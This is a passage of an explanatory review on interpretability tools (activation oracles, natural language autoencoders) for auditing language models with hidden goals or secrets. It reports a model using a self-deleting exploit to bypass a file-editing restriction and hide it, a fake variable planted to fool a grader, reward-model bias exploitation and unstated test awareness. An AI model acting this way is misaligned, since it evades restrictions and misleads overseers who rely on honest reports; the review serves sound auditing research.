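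The training data has roughly one million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' dataset. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true or a review is negative. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and must predict the tokens just before or after it. Half of that text comes from web pages and half from logged chatbot conversations. This last kind of data needs no labeling, so it can grow almost without limit, and Karvonen and colleagues compare its role to that of pre-training in ordinary language models.

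The researchers trained LoRA adapters for most models, but trained all the weights of Claude Haiku 3.5. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. More varied data generally helped, and the full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. None of the training data had to come from the studied model's own output.

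### Models that keep secrets

The most relevant tests use models trained to conceal information. Cywiński and colleagues had built three kinds by fine-tuning (further training) existing models. In Taboo, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B hints at a secret word but never says it. In User Gender, a model answers as though the user were a particular gender while denying any knowledge of it. In Secret Side Constraint, Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction given in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing the instruction.

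Karvonen and colleagues ran each suspect on a short prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" They saved the activations and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" In all three tests the activations came from supplied prompts, so the suspect did not have to write a reply.

On Taboo, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which built on the logit lens. On Secret Side Constraint, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle was almost always right on User Gender, where there are only two possible answers. Researchers had tuned the earlier methods' pipelines by hand for each task, whereas the oracle needed a single question.

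Ordinary prompting was harder to beat. The best black-box method (one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs) gave the suspect the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let it continue. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests and did worse on the third. A laboratory willing to sample from the suspect should probably try the prompting method first. A "no text" rule would exclude it, because it works by getting the suspect to write out its secret.

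Even with the winning Taboo score, the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and the result depends heavily on details of the set-up. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt data scored 4.4% when it received the activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the one from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That gain is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the earlier methods. Karvonen and colleagues could see which choice worked because they knew the secret words. They acknowledge that an auditor without known answers would find it hard to tune this choice.

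### The emergent-misalignment audit

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning. They trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first ten tokens. The oracle described the differences, and an auditing agent based on GPT-5 read ten of its descriptions and proposed a hypothesis about the training.

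A grader scored the hypotheses from 1 to 5. The agent averaged about 2 with the oracle, the same as with an earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering and needs tuning for each task. Agents that could only question the models did slightly worse.

A score of 2 means the agent got the topic roughly right, for instance finance, but noticed nothing wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher scores were barely attainable, since only one of the six models showed significant misalignment outside its topic. Yet the fine-tuned models still behaved badly within their topics, and an agent could earn at least a 3 by naming the topic and hinting that something was off. The oracle helped to find the subject of the training, but the scores are little evidence that it would have revealed anything wrong with the model.

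The activations again came from a supplied prompt. But the agent was also instructed to test its hypotheses by talking to both models, with up to 50 exchanges allowed in some settings, so the audit did not rely on internals alone. Anyone copying this design under a "no text" rule would have to remove those conversations.

### Whose weights wrote the answers

In these tests, Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle from the original instruct model (the chat model as its developer released it) rather than from the suspect, and on the original model's activations. They then applied it to the fine-tuned suspects without further training. In Taboo, the suspect and the oracle were both Gemma-2-9B and differed only in their adapters. The suspect's adapter was trained on a secret word, and the oracle's was trained to answer questions about activations.

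This arrangement helps because the oracle never learned the secret word, so it could not have recalled it from its own training, and it never learned to conceal it. If fine-tuning made a suspect model dangerous, an oracle built from the original model lacks whatever the fine-tuning added. But the oracle still has everything the original model knew. That includes its knowledge of chemistry, since fine-tuning a model to be deceptive doesn't teach it chemistry.

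The arrangement also requires a trusted ancestor similar enough to the suspect that its copy can decode the suspect's activations. The suspects in these experiments differed from their ancestors by one narrow round of training, and Karvonen and colleagues say that realistic post-training changes a model in many more ways. A laboratory worried about its newest model may have only an earlier checkpoint of that model to use, and the experiments did not test whether such a checkpoint would work.

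In Pan and colleagues' persona test, the system prompt created the persona without changing any weights, so the decoder was a trained copy of the studied model rather than of a separate, earlier version. If the studied model had been dangerous, the decoder would have started from the same dangerous weights.

### Vague and invented answers

Activation oracles did badly in tests closer to practical safety work. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles for the Qwen3 models, mostly on activations from the studied model's written reasoning. In one sample, 49.4% of responses across 77 probes were generic. A typical example was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which applies to almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often made up. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer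 was that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

Correct answers could mislead too. Because most of the training examples ask for nearby tokens, an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and it tells an investigator who already has the text nothing new. They therefore designed three tasks where it would not help:

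- For arithmetic problems, they took activations from the supplied prompt and asked what number the model was about to give. The oracle kept saying 10 or 12, whatever the problem.
- In the sycophancy task, a hint about the user's preference had changed the studied model's answer, though its written reasoning never mentioned the user. They measured how well the oracle picked out these cases by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guesswork. It reached 0.60 at best. A probe reached 0.77, but on the examples it had trained on.
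- For logic and maths problems with a crucial fact missing, they placed identical words after the complete and incomplete versions and asked whether the model lacked information. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs.

The oracles did better when they had options to choose from. Given four possible reasons why a model had just changed its line of reasoning, they picked the right one 66% of the time across 15 questions, against 47% for a language model that saw only the text. They also detected when researchers had steered a model towards talking like a pirate so weakly that its text showed no change. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the work, calls the results a meaningful negative update on the current oracles but says the faults look fixable.

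### The wording of the question

An oracle's answer can depend more on the question than on the activation. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model nearly always recommended walking. To check the oracle, Jo gave it activations from the words that stated the recommendation in 16 of the model's own replies. The oracle was right twice when asked what answer the model was going to give, seven times when asked what the model was recommending, and eleven times when asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

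The sample is tiny and the last question offers only two options. Even so, the oracle usually answered "drive" when Jo gave it activations from unrelated text, so its eleven correct answers of "walk" are unlikely to be luck. An investigator who had tried only the first wording would have concluded that the activations contained no recommendation, even though the text contained one.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports a similar result with secret words. When an oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote its answer freely, it was right 41% of the time. When the researchers instead took whichever of 20 candidate words the oracle gave the highest probability, accuracy rose to 65%. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 22% to 59%. Many of the wrong free-text answers were words like "secret"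 or "password", so the oracles had extracted more information from the activations than their written answers showed. But comparing probabilities this way requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have.

Auditors also can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence. One of the four oracles stated 100% confidence almost every time, and another gave higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This method also requires sampling ten times as much text.

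### Better oracles, at a price

Bauer and colleagues think that some of the bad results reflect poor measurement. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. On a sycophancy task, this bias held the original oracle's accuracy to 50%, but its relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. The bias may not fully explain the failure Jakkli and colleagues saw, since they reported a low AUC and the two set-ups differed.

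Bauer and colleagues also attribute some of the problem to the training data. They say many questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing. For their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the studied model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that activations from the first part might answer. The researchers also gave the oracle activations from several layers, inserted them more strongly and used the studied model's own reasoning for the token-prediction task. On their benchmark, where guessing scores zero, these changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435.

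The improved oracles still often invent things. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for narrow tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. As with SelfIE, this favours using a probe when the question is known in advance. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, a fault that may be harder to notice.

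### Trained copies under the three readings

The strict reading rules out Pan and colleagues' decoder, which is a trained copy of the studied model. It doesn't clearly rule out an oracle built from the suspect's ancestor, which shares nearly all the suspect's weights but isn't a copy of it. A laboratory that chose the strict reading because of hazardous knowledge would have good reason to bar such an oracle too. Comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of words, as Torrielli and colleagues did, satisfies even the strict reading.

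The middle reading allows trained copies because training may replace the original's dispositions. One experiment suggests that oracle training does change them. Qwen3 models lie about or refuse to discuss some topics that are censored in China. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from Qwen3 whether the model was hiding information on three such topics. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 checks with activations and in 7 of 9 without them, so it was evidently drawing on its own knowledge. The researchers suspect that oracle training had partly undone the model's restraint, though nine checks are very few. Here the loss of restraint revealed the truth, but in a model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge, it would make the trained copy's text riskier than the original's.

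Under the loose reading, the oracle's answers are acceptable, but generating native output for the source pass is not. Pan and colleagues' persona test and the secret-keeping tests followed the rule on this point because their activations came from supplied text. Jo first had to let the studied model write, as did Jakkli and colleagues in most of their tests. Bauer and colleagues' recipe requires this for training too, although for a fine-tuned suspect the training text could come from its ancestor. Investigators can avoid the problem by running the suspect only on text written by others, but then they cannot study its own reasoning during a long task, which is where Bauer and colleagues expect people to use oracles in practice.

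## Natural language autoencoders: descriptions that must rebuild the activation

LatentQA decoders and activation oracles learn to answer questions by training on labelled examples, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such labels. Its verbaliser describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

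Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method and tried it on Claude models. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the method uses an English description in place of a sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

### One training step

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the studied model. The verbaliser keeps all its layers. The researchers prompt it for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and replace one special token's embedding with the activation, scaled to a suitable length. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to ℓ, the layer the activation came from. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant turn its layer-ℓ activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

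A training step begins with a batch of activations that the studied model produced while reading ordinary text. For each activation h, the verbaliser V samples a description z, and the reconstructor R turns z into a vector R(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h).

This error trains both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with z as the input and h as the correct answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward, because its words are discrete choices and the error gives no direct gradient through them. In the version for open models, the verbaliser samples a group of descriptions for each activation, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely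 and the last less likely. The two updates happen in parallel, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from a reference model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄. An average error of 0.15 then gives an FVE of 0.7.

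### Why the verbaliser needs a warm start

Training is unstable when it starts from two unmodified copies of the studied model, because the verbaliser writes nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off snippets of text at random points, save the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. The verbaliser learns to write that description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of steps adds roughly the same amount.

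The warm start also keeps the descriptions in English. The loss does not require readable text, only text that the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without a warm start, the output became garbled while FVE kept rising. With a warm start, the descriptions stayed readable, though the writing got worse, and tests found little evidence of a hidden code.

The descriptions also kept the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings, so a third model partly shapes what an investigator reads. For those summaries, the researchers had asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. They concede that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

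The warm start needs no text from the studied model, but the reinforcement learning samples a lot of text from a trained copy of that model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each activation. This comes to about a million descriptions of up to 150 tokens for a single NLA. The reconstructor learns from these descriptions, though people need not read any of them.

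### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, described in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit that work and a similar design that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2023. Chalnev's verbaliser and reconstructor are LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. Chalnev warmed up the verbaliser on about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train activation oracles, then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

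Chalnev had the verbaliser describe 1,000 activations and rebuilt a vector from each description. The original activation closest to the rebuilt vector was the right one 95.7% of the time. But when another model used the descriptions to answer simple questions about the source text, such as whether a review was positive, it did worse than linear probes on all six tasks. For two-digit arithmetic answers, a probe found the first digit in the activation every time, while the descriptions contained it only 52% of the time.

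Chalnev concluded that the reward favours guessing the text around an activation, because similar text puts the reconstructor into a similar state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats this result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can produce text that identifies an activation without describing it. A high FVE therefore does not reliably indicate that a description answers an investigator's question.

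### The planned rhyme

One way to test a description is to change it and see whether the studied model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. Consistent with this, the NLA's description of the newline after that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and a humorous ending about one. It also included quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as a line about a white jacket.

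The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors,

Δ = R(edited) − R(original),

and added it to the model's real activation at the newline:

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the push, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

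At that strength and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

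The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector with roughly the intended effect. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because a vector built from text full of the word "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour is fragile and apparently does not occur in the public version of the model.

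In both experiments, people supplied the edited text, and the reconstructor produced only a vector. The studied model generated text when the researchers sampled completions to see the effect. For the rhyme, they could instead have supplied the second line up to its last word and compared the model's probabilities for "rabbit" and "mouse".

### Unstated awareness of being in a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities.

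From each transcript they chose 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and marked the whole transcript as aware if at least one did. More than 5% of transcripts were marked as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 no transcript stated this awareness in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%.

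Occasional errors add up because a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in a thousand did so wrongly, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The low figure for real use suggests that such errors are rare. In a second comparison, the procedure flagged two of 50 sessions from Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

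The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. Adding a vector associated with being in a test raised measured awareness on all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. More realistic prompts lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but its percentages are not the model's own estimates of how likely a test is. On a blackmail test, the NLA measured less awareness than the written text showed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell in the short passage where the model stated its suspicion.

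All these activations came from text that Opus 4.6 had already written, so a laboratory that barred native output could not have run the study in this form. It could read activations from the prompts alone, or from another model's replies, but the awareness it found there might differ from the awareness that accompanies the model's own actions.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and an auditor tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier experiment. Its training began with invented documents about a non-existent Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes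 because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it found out that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model errors.

Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, according to Anthropic's summary. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but made no difference for auditors who could search only the pretraining data, because those auditors usually found the invented documents almost immediately.

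The win rate is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still fail. It also depends on the researchers' choice to initialise the NLA from the misaligned model, which had read the invented documents. They then trained the NLA on generic text that did not mention the Oxford study. When a description referred to known reward-model biases, the verbaliser may have drawn on what it had learned from the invented documents as well as on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out knowledge the misaligned model already had.

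That knowledge probably helped the auditor. It also means that the descriptions came from the weights under suspicion, whereas Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from the model from which the suspect models were derived.

The auditor could also talk to the misaligned model. In a typical successful audit, it asked for something like a recipe, noticed that the reply oddly included chocolate, ran the NLA on the reply and found a description that linked the behaviour to reward-model bias. The auditor thus found the odd behaviour in the model's own output and used the decoded text to explain it.

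In a smaller test, the researchers gave the misaligned model nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. They read the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. As NLA training progressed, the descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study. The descriptions could therefore reveal the hidden motive without a reply from the model.

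This was easier than an audit because the researchers knew which terms to count. Mentions also spiked halfway through training, for reasons they do not understand. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the connection to reward models. An auditor who did not already know the answer would have little basis for choosing between the layers.

### The cost of 500 tokens per activation

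An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing the 50 activations from one transcript in the awareness study would take about 25,000 tokens, and describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

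The length matters for safety too, since 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 8,300 bits.

Bazzani and Mossing cut the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. How well this works depends on how widely the relevant information is spread. In models that conceal a secret word, the word showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and averaging diluted it. In another test, Qwen3-8B made up a record because a tool it needed was broken. Signs of this ran through the whole made-up passage, so averaging over more text helped until the stretch extended beyond the passage.

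More training does not always produce more useful descriptions. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved over the first 100 steps, but some then levelled off or declined while reconstruction kept improving. For instance, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind a maths answer. One likely reason is that the reward favours whatever helps rebuild the vector, which may differ from what an auditor needs.

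### Audits of released Claude models

Despite the cost, Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the model replied in Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

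Anthropic also used the verbaliser to examine suspicious behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. An early version of the model got around a restriction on editing files with an exploit that then deleted itself. In a code comment, the model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbaliser described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Sparse autoencoder features for manipulation and concealment were also active during the episode, which supports the verbaliser's description. In another case, the model used macros despite being told not to, and added an unused variable called No_macro_used, set to true. The verbaliser's text suggested that this was a trick to fool an automated grader, though Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader had caused the behaviour.

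The same audit measured evaluation awareness at the colon after "Assistant", just before each reply. In simulated tests, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, most of it unstated, compared with only seven of about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions. The first such colon in a conversation comes before the model has written anything, so investigators could use it even under a ban on native output, but later colons follow the model's own replies.

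By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic was using NLAs for bulk screening. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports screening tens of thousands of training episodes, with 50 activations from each. About 5% of episodes showed signs of reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned, and 0.5% showed signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

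Screening even 20,000 episodes would produce a million decoded descriptions, too many for people to read, so a classifier based on Claude judged them. Because the text passed directly from one model to another, a person would probably not notice if it carried something beyond its plain meaning.

### Describing the difference between two models

Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model that already has an NLA. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit, and tests whether the original model's verbaliser still works on the copy. On twelve Taboo models, each with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word, the original models' verbalisers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

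A more direct approach is to describe only what fine-tuning changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) passed the activation differences caused by fine-tuning to the original model's NLA verbaliser. Because NLAs learn only from whole activations, they first checked whether the verbaliser could handle vector arithmetic. They combined activations for word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected answer, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

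An original model's NLA also reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned copies fairly well, though for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. Qwen2.5-7B's NLA was unusable on a version of the model with extensive further training on code. The original model's verbaliser can therefore often be used in place of a suspect copy's own, but only if further training has not changed the copy too much.

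The differences revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions were in the fixed opening of the prompt, before the user's message, where activations do not depend on what the user asks. The researchers therefore did not need to find a good question or have the model generate any text. Some successes were weak evidence, because the verbaliser mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret. For Qwen2.5-7B, further training on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named it from 9.2% to 35.8% on models not used in the training.

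NLAs were less successful at describing broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran an emergent-misalignment audit on three models, similar to that of Karvonen and colleagues, and again graded an agent's hypotheses from 1 to 5.

| What the auditing agent had | Questions it put to the models | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering | 0 | 3.55 |
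| Activation oracle | 0 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 0 | 2.67 |
| No interpretability tool | 5 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre label, such as a blog-style article, and to mention the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent mistook the label for the main finding. Even so, an agent that had an NLA but couldn't see the models' replies did better than one that could only question the models.

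### NLAs under a "no text" rule

The strict reading rules out using a verbaliser trained from the suspect, as in the auditing game. It also rules out training one, because every training step samples text from a copy of the suspect. Whether it allows an NLA built from the suspect's ancestor is unclear, as it is for an activation oracle built from the ancestor. Running a reconstructor on text that people wrote is acceptable because it produces only vectors, but training one alongside a verbaliser is not acceptable.

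NLA training gives mixed support to the middle reading's assumption that training replaces the original model's dispositions. The reward favours descriptions that carry information about the activation, so it may lead the verbaliser to report things that a deceptive model would hide. But the penalty that helps keep the text readable also limits how far the verbaliser can change. Bazzani and Mossing penalised drift from the verbaliser as it was at the end of its warm start. Chalnev penalised drift from the unmodified model, which pulls the verbaliser's writing towards that of the model the rule is meant to silence.

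Under the loose reading, the descriptions are acceptable, arguably more clearly than an oracle's answers, because the verbaliser is only prompted to say what a vector contains and cannot be prompted for dangerous details. The source passes are harder to justify. The awareness study, the investigation of the self-deleting exploit and the screening of Opus 4.8's training all used activations from text that the studied model had written. The nine-prompt test and the comparison of activations before the user's message complied with the rule, and both tested for something that training had put into the model's weights.

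## Whether the words come from the activation or from the model that writes them

A verbaliser that correctly names a company's chief executive may have extracted only the company from the activation and supplied the name from its own training. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that its words came from the activation. SelfIE's relevancy score doesn't show which source the name came from, because an activation that identified only the company would also make the name more likely.

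The verbaliser samples its text z from a distribution P(z | h, q, W), where h is the activation, q is the prompt or question, and W is the verbaliser's weights. To measure what h contributes, researchers have to vary h while holding q and W fixed. For instance, they can withhold the activation or take it from a model that never learned the fact in question.

Someone studying a dangerous model usually wants privileged information, meaning information in the model's internals that nobody could get from its input or by questioning it. If most of a description comes from W, the investigator may be learning about the verbaliser instead. W also affects the text channel, because all of it is available for every word. Even if the investigator inserts a single vector and asks a narrow question, the text can draw on anything in W.

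### Questions that the input already answers

Earlier papers tested Patchscopes and the LatentQA decoder on attributes such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated six of these tasks with a control that used no activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original input text followed by the question and compared its answers with those of verbalisers built from the same model.

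The model that saw only text averaged 0.64, the same as the trained decoder, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, the decoder 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. The Llama decoder did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and playing positions, but significantly worse on which country a food comes from.

The decoder never saw the text, so it must have got the subject of each question from the activations. But an investigator who has the prompt could have given it to any copy of Llama, asked the same question, and done equally well. High scores on these tasks are therefore no evidence of privileged information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say they expect a language model with the full input to score highly on the five tests they used to track NLA training.

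Li and colleagues also tested whether activations hold enough information to rebuild the input. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn layer-15 activations back into the text that produced them, a procedure called activation inversion. They then gave an ordinary Llama model the question and the rebuilt text, but no activations. When the inverter had the activations from every position, Llama's answers again averaged 0.64.

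Reconstructions from a single activation are rougher. Answers based on these reconstructions averaged about 0.31 with the better of two inverters. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but it again had several attempts at each question, one for every insertion layer. With one source layer and one insertion layer, it averaged about 0.10.

These results show that verbalisers could get their scores by reconstructing the input, but they don't prove that verbalisers work this way. Jakkli and colleagues found that activation oracles often paraphrase nearby text, which makes the explanation more credible. To rule it out, researchers need to ask questions that can't be answered from the input.

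### People who exist only in one model's weights

Li and colleagues wrote such questions about invented people. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the studied model on biographies and interviews until it had learned these facts, but did not show them to the verbaliser. Each test input named a person but not the attribute in question, so a verbaliser could answer reliably only if the activations carried what the studied model had learned.

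In the easiest version, a person's attributes fit the associations of their name. The decoder named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that saw only the text got 36% right without having learned anything about these people. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them. The decoder's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the attribute. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the studied model had learned.

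The hardest version used invented names and attributes, and both Patchscopes and the decoder scored zero on all six attributes. In this version, a verbaliser has to write the name of a food or country it has never seen, so it could fail to spell the name even if the activation clearly represented it.

The researchers then taught the verbaliser the facts as well, using a larger set of invented people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Finally, they reversed the original arrangement by teaching the facts to the verbaliser but not to the studied model. The scores below are averaged over the six attributes.

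| Which model had learned about the people | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only the studied model | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbaliser | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The scores in the bottom row were slightly higher than when both models had learned the facts. They would have been close to zero if verbalisers faithfully translated what the studied model knew. Presumably the activation supplied the person's name and the verbaliser supplied the favourite food. Guessing may explain part of these scores, since a verbaliser that has learned ten possible answers will be right at least a tenth of the time by chance, and Patchscopes gets several attempts per question. But guessing can't explain why the studied model's knowledge made no visible difference.

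The middle row resembles the auditing game, where the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 and its NLA had both learned from the invented documents about an Oxford study. The reverse test suggests a simple control, in which the same verbaliser receives activations from a version of Haiku that was never trained on the documents. If the verbaliser's output still mentions the study, the words come from the verbaliser.

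### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues took up this challenge in the activation-oracle paper. The original PersonaQA was unreleased, so they built their own version with 100 people and shuffled attributes. "Maria Silva", for example, might like pizza and the board game mancala. They fine-tuned the studied models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews per person. In the source pass, a model read only "My name is" and the person's name, and the oracle then answered open questions about the person, such as their favourite food.

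The oracle came from the original model and never learned about these people. With the full training mixture, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the untrained models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though its score was roughly the same across training mixtures. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how Haiku absorbed the facts or from differences in how they trained its oracle.

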